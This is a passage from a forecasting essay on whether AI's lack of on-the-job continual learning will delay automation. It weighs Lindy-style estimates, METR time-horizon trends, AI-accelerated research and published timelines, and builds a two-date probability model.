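| Finding the idea | 7 years, counted from modern deep learning in 2010 | Up to 32 months, together with the proof | Unknown, and zero if a published method works |
| Proving it at scale | About 3 years | Part of the same 32 months | Months to a couple of years |
| Building it into products | About 2½ years | Very little | Little for notes, longer for separate weights |
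| Gathering experience | None | None | Days to years, depending on the job |

The last column is a judgement. Proving a new method at scale should take less time than it did for the transformer, because large developers already have the computing power. The largest published test of Hope used a model with 1.3 billion weights, trained on 100 billion tokens. Training a model with 100 billion weights on 2 trillion tokens would take about 1,500 times as much computing, by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token. If each processor performs 400 trillion operations a second, that is about 830,000 processor-hours, or $2.5 million at $3 an hour. A method that updates its weights as it runs would cost more, and the first attempt would probably fail, but a leading developer could afford dozens of attempts.

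The length of the product stage depends on where the model stores what it learns. Better note-taking could reach customers with the next model. If each client needed separate weights, developers would have to build new software to run them and a way to check each update, which could easily take a year or more.

Neither earlier advance required models to gather experience after release, because developers had already trained them. An AI accountant might catch up within days by working through last year's invoices and corrections, but an AI campaign manager would need to work on real campaigns. Copies of an AI could pool some of what they learn. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel relays AI researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents doing different jobs could bring their lessons back to a central model, which would absorb them in batches. Patel expects diminishing returns,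 because the first thousand AI consultants would each learn a lot and the next thousand would learn less.

### Guessing from the time since the last advance

The search for the idea is the hardest part to estimate. Alexander's post, from May 2026, is addressed to people who think language models can never become AGI and who conclude that AGI must be far off. He argues that the conclusion doesn't follow, because even a very large advance could come soon. He relies on Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted *t* years will probably last about *t* more. His figures fit this formula:

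chance of an equal advance within *x* years = *x* / (*t* + *x*).

The formula follows from the assumption that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances of the same size. If the gap is *G* years long, the fraction already passed, *t*/*G*, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The next advance comes within *x* years if *G* is at most *t* + *x*, which means the fraction is at least *t*/(*t* + *x*). The chance of that is 1 − *t*/(*t* + *x*), or *x*/(*t* + *x*).

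Nine years had passed since the transformer, so the chance of an equally large advance is 3/12, or 25 per cent, within three years and 9/18, or 50 per cent, within nine. The chance reaches 75 per cent at 27 years and 90 per cent at 81. Alexander points out that people who expect language models to become AGI without a new paradigm also think it will take about three to five years. Someone who thinks AGI requires another advance as large as the transformer should therefore give a substantial chance to nearly the same dates.

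The result depends heavily on which past advance one starts from:

| Starting point | Years passed by 2026 | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | Chance within 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 8 months | 2 years | 60% |
| Chatbots trained on human feedback (2022) | 4 | 16 months | 4 years | 43% |
| Transformer (2017) | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 25% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 5 years | 16 years | 16% |
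| Early neural networks (1950s) | About 70 | 23 years | 70 years | 4% |

The estimated chance of finding the missing innovation within three years ranges from 4 to 60 per cent, depending almost entirely on how big one already thinks the innovation is. Alexander accepts that this is the key question, and he chooses the transformer as his comparison because prominent sceptics usually say the field went wrong with language models. Someone who doubts only that models can learn at work might choose a different comparison. Training a model to keep better notes would be a new kind of training for an existing design, as reasoning models were. Replacing most of the network with something like Hope would be closer to the transformer. Getting a model to learn as much from a single campaign as a person does might take an advance as large as deep learning.

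Counting from when the problem appeared is as defensible as counting from the transformer, and it gives a much lower chance of a quick solution. Researchers first documented catastrophic forgetting in 1989, and 37 years without a full solution gives about an 8 per cent chance of one within three years.

Counting calendar years gives 1990, when few people worked on neural networks, the same weight as 2026. An alternative is to assume that research effort doubles every three years and that the next advance will take as much total effort as researchers have put in since the last one. Every starting point in the table then gives a median wait of 1.4 to 3 years. These waits are too short if ideas get harder to find as a field matures. Alexander says that this effect and the growth in researcher numbers usually cancel out, leaving the time between advances roughly constant. He thinks researcher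 numbers are now growing fast enough to shorten that time, so he treats the Lindy figure as an upper bound.

A bigger weakness is that the next advance as large as the transformer might not improve memory. If there is an even chance that it would, the 25 per cent estimate falls to about 12 per cent. The choice of landmarks is also easy to dispute. Alexander's list has no entries between 1967 and 2010, so it omits the 1980s work that made backpropagation the standard way to train neural networks.

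### Whether a stall would bring the new idea

Alexander's second argument is that new paradigms have tended to become useful when an old one stopped improving with scale. Language models still improve with scale, so the leading laboratories have little reason to pursue anything else. If scaling stopped working, he expects a few months of confusion while they tried the proposals they already had, until one worked and progress resumed from where it had stopped. If he is right, the best forecast is to extrapolate the present trend, even for someone who believes that language models will stop improving with scale.

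If he is right, his first estimate is much weaker. The nine years since the transformer would mainly show that nobody needed a replacement, so they would be poor evidence of how long it takes to find one when it is needed.

The argument is strongest when progress visibly stalls, but a missing ability to learn on the job might never cause a visible stall. Scores on short, separate tasks could keep rising while the AI accountant still made the same mistake every week. Patel observes that models are becoming more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate pessimists predict. Laboratories that follow the scores would see no reason to change course, although they might eventually do so if they lost sales because customers were disappointed.

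The "few months" estimate also assumes that one of the existing proposals works. Google's researchers are already developing Titans and Hope, and Sutskever's company exists to look for new ideas, so the search has started without waiting for progress to stall. That should shorten the wait, but it also means that some people have already tried the obvious proposals and have not yet solved the problem.

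Patel also argues that laboratories' spending suggests they don't expect models to learn on the job soon. They pay for practice environments that teach models to use particular programs, such as a web browser or Excel, and he says most of this would be a waste if they did. But a company that thought a memory method was 50 per cent likely within two years would still buy the environments, as insurance and to earn revenue in the meantime. The spending is good evidence that the laboratories aren't certain of a quick solution, but weak evidence of anything more.

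### What algorithmic progress consists of

Researchers regularly measure one kind of algorithmic progress, the growth of *algorithmic efficiency*. Efficiency triples when training a model of the same ability takes a third of the computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the recent estimates. A 2024 estimate found that efficiency grew by a factor of 3 a year for pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. For the whole training process, Whitfill and colleagues estimated a factor of 3.5 a year in 2025, and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated a factor of 10 a year in 2026. Over five years, the lowest of these rates would multiply efficiency by 243 and the highest by 100,000.

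None of these rates measures how often new abilities arrive. Efficiency could triple every year through cleaner data and faster code alone, and Millidge argues that most algorithmic progress is in fact progress in data. A forecaster can use these rates to estimate when a known method will need little compute, but they are little help in predicting when someone will think of a new method.

How the gains are distributed matters more. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They removed the improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer to get a "retro" version, and compared both with an LSTM, the older kind of network that transformers replaced. In small models, the improvements that work equally well at any size produced little total gain, and most of it came from a few of them. The researchers then ran the designs at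 several scales to test whether the largest historical gains came from changes that help more as models grow.

Cunningham and colleagues consider the evidence for such a bias conclusive. They report resulting rates of progress of 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times a year at the frontier, which compound over ten years to factors of 58 and about 9,500. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of the progress at the frontier depended on model size.

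This makes it risky to judge Titans or Hope by their small published tests. A memory method could look mediocre at a billion weights and be excellent at a trillion, or the reverse. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM, for example, grew with scale. Finding out requires paying for a large test. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the past bias may also reflect where people looked, since laboratories that planned to build bigger models had reason to look for methods that suit large models.

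Scale also affects whether more researchers would shorten the wait. If an idea's benefits appear only in a large model, a laboratory with ten times as many researchers and the same number of chips will have more ideas than it can test. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese developers are similar. These figures show that research uses a great deal of computing, but they don't show that a shortage of computing limits it.

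In 2025, Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative price of researchers and computing to estimate how easily a laboratory can replace one with the other, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues propose an easier method, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. If doubling both helped far more than doubling either alone, each would be limiting the gains from more of the other.

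Finding a new memory method is probably limited more by ideas than by computing, while proving that it works is probably limited more by computing. Testing for lasting improvement also takes months of realistic work, which extra researchers or chips can't replace.

### Whether AI will find the method itself

Patel finds it very implausible that automated researchers will discover how to learn from experience, because people have worked on the problem for most of a century and these researchers would lack a learning ability that children have. A commenter on his essay replies that they could speed up ordinary AI research without that ability, by writing all the code, analysing experiments and suggesting the next ones. The commenter thinks a discovery 5 to 15 years away at the present pace could then take 1 to 3 years.

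The commenter's general argument is stronger, because faster experiments would help people find the method even if the AI systems running them learned nothing from one week to the next. But the reply depends on speeding up the whole process fivefold. Even if AI did its share of the work instantly, that would be possible only if the rest took at most a fifth of the original time. Large training runs and long tests could easily take more than that.

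#### How much AI speeds up research now

Anthropic keeps an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Claude does this work under human supervision, and it can lead a piece of work without having had the idea for it.

In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling of progress. This is compatible with the index, because if Claude did a quarter of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only a third faster.

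Anthropic's share prospectus suggests that this could change soon. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that in the first version, from October, the company already warned that new models might develop too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI.

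Anthropic filed an amended version on 2 November, according to the Romanian news report *Anthropic avertizează asupra riscului de a pierde controlul asupra inteligenței artificiale*. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese article from 凤凰网, gives the new passage at length. Anthropic says it may soon reach "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", based on internal measurements and its expectations for the next generation of models. This is a threshold in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic says no current model has crossed the threshold, but it is still evaluating the data. It also admits that it has in the past failed to notice large accelerations in its research until after they happened.

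The admission makes the September finding less reassuring, since another acceleration could already have begun. But companies have other reasons to include such a warning in a prospectus. Sceptics can dismiss the claim as advertising, as 凤凰网 notes, and companies also list risks to protect themselves from lawsuits. The warning is therefore some evidence that Anthropic's staff expect a speed-up, but it does not measure one.

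Anthropic might also limit the speed-up deliberately. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company doesn't expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and build new frontier models without meaningful human oversight, and that it is considering a policy change to keep people in control. If people have to understand each step, research can go only as fast as they can follow it.

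#### When the speed-up would feed itself

Better AI speeds up research, which produces better algorithms and so better AI. Cunningham and colleagues work out how strong this loop must be for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or computing. In their simplified calculation, the condition is

*r* × *e* × 6.5 > 1.

Here *r* is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, and *e* is the gain in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. The 6.5 is an estimate of how strongly a model's capabilities respond to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, so *r* is 1 and *e* must be at least 15 per cent.

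They estimate the actual figure at 9 per cent a point. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, at a time when models had gained about 16 points since the first coding agents, and 9 per cent compounded over 16 points is roughly a fourfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is very likely an overestimate. A survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling over 16 points is only about 4 per cent a point.

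The conclusion that the loop is still too weak is less certain than it looks from these figures. If algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, as Ho estimates, *r* roughly doubles and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent estimate. But OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing spent on internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Research effort may therefore be growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. They also expect the gain per point to keep rising.

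Even if AI falls short of the threshold, it could still shorten the wait. If research became two or three times as fast and stayed at that pace, a nine-year search would take three to five years.

#### Whether the speed-up would reach memory

AI may speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues expect it to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures. They show how this unevenness could stop a burst of progress. If training has two necessary steps that cost the same, and AI makes one a hundred times cheaper while nobody improves the other, the total cost falls by only about half, and further work on the first step reduces it very little.

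Memory research lies between these cases. An agent can try thousands of small changes to a method and score each on something like Continual Learning Bench. But a method that does best over 120 hands of poker may not work over a year in an accounts department, and testing whether it does is slow. There is also some evidence that AI's research judgement is improving. When Anthropic compared choices that its researchers and Claude had made in AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for the models of 2025. However, choosing the next experiment in a project is easier than deciding what the project should be.

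Progress on narrow tasks could still produce the missing method by accident. Cunningham and colleagues give a very similar example, in which a system optimizing only for benchmark scores discovers an algorithm that learns from little data and updates its weights during deployment. Progress would then quickly spread to a broad range of tasks.

### Arriving gradually or all at once

Patel expects continual learning to develop the way in-context learning did. GPT-3 showed in 2020 how powerful in-context learning could be, and developers have improved it since. In December 2025 he predicted that laboratories would probably release a first version of continual learning in 2026, but that reaching human level might take another 5 to 10 years. He also expected rivals to work out how the first version was built and copy it, as DeepSeek did with reasoning models, so no company would gain a runaway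 lead.

*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* argues for a shorter wait. An overhang here means that the necessary methods already exist but developers haven't yet put them to full use. The essay predicts that techniques like those in Titans and Hope will appear in leading models before long, and that AGI could come sooner than most people expect if these techniques scale and no other major obstacle appears. If there is an overhang, the wait for discovery is already over, though the essay accepts that the winning method may look quite different.

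So far, public progress looks more gradual. On Epoch AI's board game, the leading models showed no measurable benefit from practice in July 2026 and a modest one in October, without anyone announcing a new memory architecture. A sudden change could still come if a laboratory tested a large version of Hope privately and released it once it worked. Outsiders would see years of small published experiments before the product appeared.

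Even a sudden discovery would affect jobs at different times, because AI might need days to gather enough experience for bookkeeping and years for election campaigns. In Patel's gradual scenario, jobs would be affected in much the same order but over a decade, because early versions of the innovation would be good enough for bookkeeping long before they could judge a political ally's loyalty.

A forecaster can combine these possibilities by assigning each a probability. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a published method will be enough, that any new idea will be as hard to find as the transformer's successor, and that proving a method, turning it into products and gaining experience with them will take two years in total. If no published method is enough, the chance of a working system within five years is 25 per cent. The overall chance is then 30 per cent plus a quarter of the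 remaining 70, or about 48 per cent. Assuming instead that a new idea would be as hard to find as deep learning was lowers the overall chance only to 41 per cent, so in this example it matters more whether an existing method works than how hard a new one would be to find.

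## Putting the bottleneck into a timeline forecast

To automate the accountant's job, an AI system needs both a memory method that works and enough skill at accounting, so the date depends on when it will have both. Forecasters usually estimate when AI will have enough skill by extending a past trend, most often one from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

### What the time horizon measures

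A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, times them, and gives the same tasks to each model. It then fits a curve for the model's chance of success:

chance = 1 ÷ (1 + (*d* ÷ *h*)^β),

where *d* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If β is 1, the model has an 80 per cent chance at tasks a quarter as long as *h* and a 99 per cent chance at tasks a hundredth as long. A model with a 12-hour horizon would then be 99 per cent reliable only on tasks of about seven minutes, which matters to a company that wants it to pay invoices unsupervised.

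*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure. It estimated a horizon of around 110 minutes for leading models such as OpenAI's o3 and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) admits that this made her January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year look much too cautious. She warns against taking the 12 hours literally, since the 95 per cent interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR has few tasks that long, and it often has to guess how long they take people.

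Growth has been faster since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* puts it at about tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) uses a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months.

In May, METR warned on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the evidence on 20 November. The update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

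The 80 per cent horizon was about 4 hours in early 2026. As of April, Kokotajlo's median requirement for an Automated Coder was an 80 per cent horizon of one year, or about 2,000 working hours. That is 500 times longer, or nine doublings. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, it would reach one year in early 2029, or in mid-2031 if each doubling takes seven months. Kokotajlo's median forecast was earlier, mid-2028, partly because in his model AI also speeds up its own development.

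Some doublings of the time horizon are harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are nearly equally difficult for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth in time horizons overstates how much the models improved, although difficulty rises more regularly at the task lengths that matter now.

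### What the trend leaves out

METR's tasks do require a model to remember what it has done earlier in the same task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of debugging a complex system, where understanding each new problem requires knowing what has already been tried. But METR runs each task six times independently, so no attempt can benefit from an earlier one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third, whereas a person might do better after several failed attempts.

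METR also doesn't count a long series of short tasks as one long task. It treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. That is sensible for measuring difficulty, but it doesn't capture whether memory helps a system do the last task better than the first. This matters for the accountant because much of the job is a series of short tasks.

The human times also come from people who were new to the work. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors and says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work.

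In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from company data that benchmarks greatly overstate the length of real tasks that models can complete. Inside AI companies, models succeeded 80 per cent of the time on real tasks lasting about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised OpenAI's figure to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

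Part of that gap comes from a difference in units. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's contractors. If so, a task that METR counts as five hours would take an expert in the workplace half an hour. That would explain a factor of ten in the gap at OpenAI and leave a factor of about three for messier work and other causes. The factor of ten also roughly measures how much faster experience makes a person, though it combines general expertise with knowledge of one workplace.

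Forecasters can interpret the trend in two ways. The first is that it omits memory, because the tasks never test learning from one job to the next. A forecaster who accepts this should extend the trend and add a separate condition for memory. The second is that the trend already includes innovations such as reasoning models, without which it would have slowed. A forecaster who extends it is then assuming that innovations will continue at the same pace, and a better memory method may be one of them.

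The second reading is more convincing for software. A year-long programming task would require a system to learn a lot along the way, so if poor memory prevented that, the horizon trend should flatten as tasks get longer. It had not visibly flattened by late 2026. The first reading is better for the accountant and the campaign manager, because horizons could keep growing for years without any system having to remember a supplier or an ally from one task to the next.

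### A model with two dates

If a job needs the innovation, full automation arrives when the trend reaches the required skill or when developers have found the innovation and put it into use, whichever is later. If the job doesn't need it, only the first date matters.

For any year, let *S* be the chance that AI has the skill by then, *M* the chance that the innovation is in use, and *N* the chance that the job needs it. If the three are independent, the chance of full automation is

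*P* = *S* × (1 − *N*) + *S* × *M* × *N* = *S* × [1 − *N* × (1 − *M*)].

Suppose *S* is 60 per cent by 2030, *M* is 40 per cent and *N* is 50 per cent. Then *P* is 0.6 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.6), or 42 per cent. Without the memory condition, *P* would be 60 per cent, so the possible bottleneck lowers it by 18 percentage points.

The two dates probably aren't independent. Faster research would bring both forward, and a war over Taiwan's chip factories would push both back. With the strongest possible positive link, the skill arrives by 2030 in every case where the innovation does. The chance of having both by then rises from 24 to 40 per cent, and *P* rises to 50 per cent. The link could also be negative, since developers may neglect memory while scaling goes well. In the extreme case, at most one of the two arrives by 2030, and *P* is 30 per cent.

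The table varies one input at a time and keeps the others at their original values.

| Input | Low and high values | Chance of full automation by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill arrives by 2030 | 40% and 80% | 28% and 56% |
| The job needs the innovation | 30% and 70% | 49% and 35% |
| Innovation is in use by 2030 | 20% and 60% | 36% and 48% |
| Link between the two dates | Most negative and most positive | 30% and 50% |

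The skill trend affects the forecast most, so a forecaster with limited time should probably spend most of it on that trend, even if an argument about memory prompted the forecast. The amount by which the bottleneck lowers the forecast probability depends about equally on all three probabilities. It ranges from 11 to 25 points as *N* varies, and from 12 to 24 points as either of the others does.

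To turn this into years, a forecaster needs probabilities for several dates. Suppose they run as follows, with *N* still at 50 per cent.

| By the end of | Skill | Innovation | Full automation | Full automation if the job certainly needs the innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 25% | 25% | 10% |
| 2030 | 60% | 40% | 42% | 24% |
| 2033 | 75% | 60% | 60% | 45% |

Interpolating between the rows moves the median date from the end of 2029 to the spring of 2032, a delay of a little over two years. There is no delay if notes turn out to be enough, but if the job does need the innovation, the median falls after 2033, a delay of more than four years. An employer deciding whether to train new accountants should plan for those two cases instead of the average, which describes neither well.

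### Coding, AI research and the whole economy

The inputs differ a lot by target, so one run of the model can't cover every target. The figures below are again illustrations for 2030, with *M* fixed at 40 per cent.

| Target | Skill | Job needs the innovation | Full automation | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding at an AI developer | 85% | 15% | 77% | 8 |
| AI research | 70% | 35% | 55% | 15 |
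| All remote work | 50% | 70% | 29% | 21 |
| The whole economy, including physical work | 20% | 80% | 10% | 10 |

Coding gets the highest figure for skill because METR's tasks are mostly coding, and a low figure for needing the innovation because much of what a programmer needs to know is in the code. Remote work as a whole gets a higher figure for needing it because it includes jobs like managing campaigns and running lawsuits. In the last row, the bottleneck nearly halves the chance of automation but lowers it by fewer percentage points than in the row above. Robotics would delay the automation of most of the economy in 2030 anyway, so a missing memory method often causes no extra delay.

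The trend is also less certain outside software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential growth but very different horizon lengths, and METR expects horizons across all valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. A hundredfold gap is fewer than seven doublings, or a little over two years if each takes four months.

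That estimate depends on the other fields improving as fast as software. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. At seven months per doubling, the same hundredfold gap would take almost four years to close.

### If AI research comes first

These targets also affect one another. If AI research needs less lasting memory than other work, AI could automate the research first and then find the method needed to automate the accountant's job.

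Two forecasts from June 2025 show how much a timeline can depend on this bottleneck. In an essay for Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Patel gave even odds that by 2028 AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing the receipts. His date for AI that learns on the job as well as a person does, in any white-collar work, was 2032, four years later. Kokotajlo replied that he roughly agreed about the taxes but expected AI to learn on the job that well by the end of 2028. He thought an AI able to replace programmers would speed up research so much that an innovation that intuitively seemed to belong in 2032 would arrive in the same year as that AI.

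Suppose human researchers alone would have the memory method in use at the start of 2036, but AI automates research at the start of 2029 and makes it five times as fast. The remaining seven years of work then take 1.4 years, so the method arrives in spring 2030. If AI has the skill for accountancy at the start of 2030, waiting for the method delays the automation of accountancy by a few months instead of six years. If two of the seven years are for trials in real workplaces, which faster research can't shorten, the method arrives at the start of 2032 and the delay is two years.

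The ordering argument also gives a reason for the positive link between the two dates, because the same automated researchers would improve both accounting skill and memory.

Greenblatt, commenting on the same essay, expected AI to automate research before it could learn from as few examples as the best people do. An AI developer can make up for slow learning by building many practice environments, using a lot of computing power to learn from scarce feedback, and training a skill once so that every copy can use it. He still put his median for dramatic change at roughly 2032, much closer to Patel's date for learning on the job than to Kokotajlo's.

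#### Whether research judgement needs experience too

The argument fails if good research also depends on years of learning at work. A senior researcher may distrust a promising result because she has seen many others disappear in larger models. If models can't learn this judgement in training before release, AI research has the same bottleneck as accountancy. Automated researchers would then arrive too late to help find the memory method, although faster coding would still shorten the search.

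METR's November tests give this objection some support. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America, which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review, writes that the staff considered none of them useful. That summary may be too blunt if some were borderline, but the result is poor for a task so close to METR's own work. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show weak judgement, but they don't establish that a lack of experience caused it.

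Unlike most offices, an AI laboratory has records of thousands of experiments that it can train a model on, and it can repeat a small experiment in hours. A model could well learn judgement about small experiments this way. Judgement about which ideas will still work in the largest models is harder to train, because a company makes few such models and each one is very expensive. So the ordering argument is probably right about much of the research, but doubtful about decisions on the largest models. A forecaster might allow for this by giving AI research a lower *N* than accountancy, as in the table above, but not zero.

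### What published forecasts assume about memory

*AI 2027*, the scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusual in describing the memory advances it expects. In the scenario, developers first fine-tune the model again every week, then every day, increasingly with data from real work. Partway through 2027, after automation has sped up research, they replace this clumsy method with a more elegant one. A related advance, "neuralese recurrence and memory", lets the model pass rich internal information forward instead of relying on written notes.

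Those dates have not come yet, so the assumptions can't be tested, and the early signs are mixed. The public example closest to the first stage is still Cursor's rapidly updated model, which learns one narrow task. A commenter on Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* who explained the scenario already expected the sequence to take longer than *AI 2027* forecasts. But the research speed-up that is supposed to produce the elegant method may be ahead of schedule.

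#### The November 2026 revisions

The evidence for that speed-up is a METR report of 5 November on Anthropic. METR's researchers worked with the company's internal data between August and October. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. They attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though this figure is very uncertain.

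In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone had multiplied the pace of progress by 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. They now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

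None of the methods in their summary has a separate date for a memory innovation. They extrapolate research taste, the speed-up that staff report, and the share of research tasks that AI automates. If an AI needs better memory to replace researchers, those trends have to include that improvement. This applies the second reading of the trend to research instead of software tasks.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had already added two alternatives to METR's horizons, revenue and the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. It did so partly because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. Both alternatives capture some of the effect of poor memory, since an assistant that repeats its mistakes saves less time and earns less money. But forecasters measure both while people still do the work that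 AI can't, so neither directly tests full automation.

The two-date model gives a quick check on the white-collar forecast. *N* is the chance that white-collar work needs a new memory method, and *M* is the chance that one exists by the end of 2027. If the two are independent, the chance of full automation by then can't exceed (1 − *N*) + *N* × *M*, even if AI is certain to have the skill. Someone who puts *N* at 70 per cent and *M* at 20 per cent can't go above 44 per cent. To reach 65 per cent, she would have to lower *N* or raise *M*.

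METR's report offers little help with that. According to Infobae, METR found no sign of major obstacles in algorithms, computing or data over the next 12 months, but said its understanding had changed several times and it lacked confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so outsiders can't tell whether memory was among the obstacles METR considered. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic called the missing evidence proprietary and thought it could help competitors.

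The cause of the acceleration is also in dispute. METR was sure that faster growth in computing didn't explain it. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He adds that OpenAI's internal task lengths grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's chart would predict.

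Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after the METR report. That shift is larger than the median delay from memory in the worked example, and it came mostly from one heavily redacted document. Mowshowitz thinks the direction is right but that some people are overreacting. He puts the probability of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent.

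#### Slower forecasts

Patel's 2032 date is for the memory ability itself. In December 2025 he expected that by 2030 developers would have made significant progress on continual learning and would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but would not have automated all knowledge work. He expected AGI within a decade or two, defining it as something like the ability to completely automate 95 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. Mowshowitz's post lists Patel among the people who revised their forecasts after METR's report, so the older dates may no longer be his view.

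In October 2025, Karpathy expected the weaknesses of AI agents to take about a decade to fix. The lack of continual learning is only one of those weaknesses, so his estimate covers more than memory.

| Forecast | Made in | What should arrive | Date | Treatment of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel | June 2025 | Learning on the job as well as a person, in any white-collar work | Even odds by 2032 | This is the event |
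| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | The same | Even odds by the end of 2028 | Follows automated coding |
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Agents without their present weaknesses | About 2035 | One of several problems |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Median of mid-2028 | No separate date |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | No separate date |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI able to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 | No separate date |

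Much of the spread between forecasts comes from differing definitions. AI could replace a laboratory's programmers in 2028 and not beat strong professionals at every desk job until 2040. But definitions can't fully explain the gap between the latest forecast from Lifland's team and Patel's from December 2025, because both concern something close to the automation of all office work. The team gives that a 35 to 65 per cent chance before 2028, while Patel expected it within a decade or two.

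### How fast things would move afterwards

A memory bottleneck could also change how quickly AI spreads once the bottleneck is gone. Patel expects change to start late and then happen very rapidly. Copies of a model that learns on the job could combine what they learn, so one AI would in effect be learning every job at once. He thinks such a system might become superintelligent quite quickly without any further algorithmic progress.

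Pooling experience across AI systems would help most with variety, such as rare kinds of invoice, and much less with anything that takes months to unfold. A thousand AI accountants that share their experience would collect a thousand working days, or about four years of work, in a single day. Because all of it would come from the same day, none of them would have followed a company through to its year-end close, or seen a supplier make a promise and learned months later whether it was kept. Confidentiality would further limit what they could share.

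Patel also thinks companies would adopt such systems quickly. He rejects the common explanation that AI has spread slowly because firms need time to adapt. He notes that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is risky and new employees are slow to train. An AI with human abilities could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and the firm could copy an AI worker that had already done the job well. This argument is plausible for the accountant, whose employer already knows how to check accounts, but less convincing where the law requires a licensed person or customers want to deal with a human.

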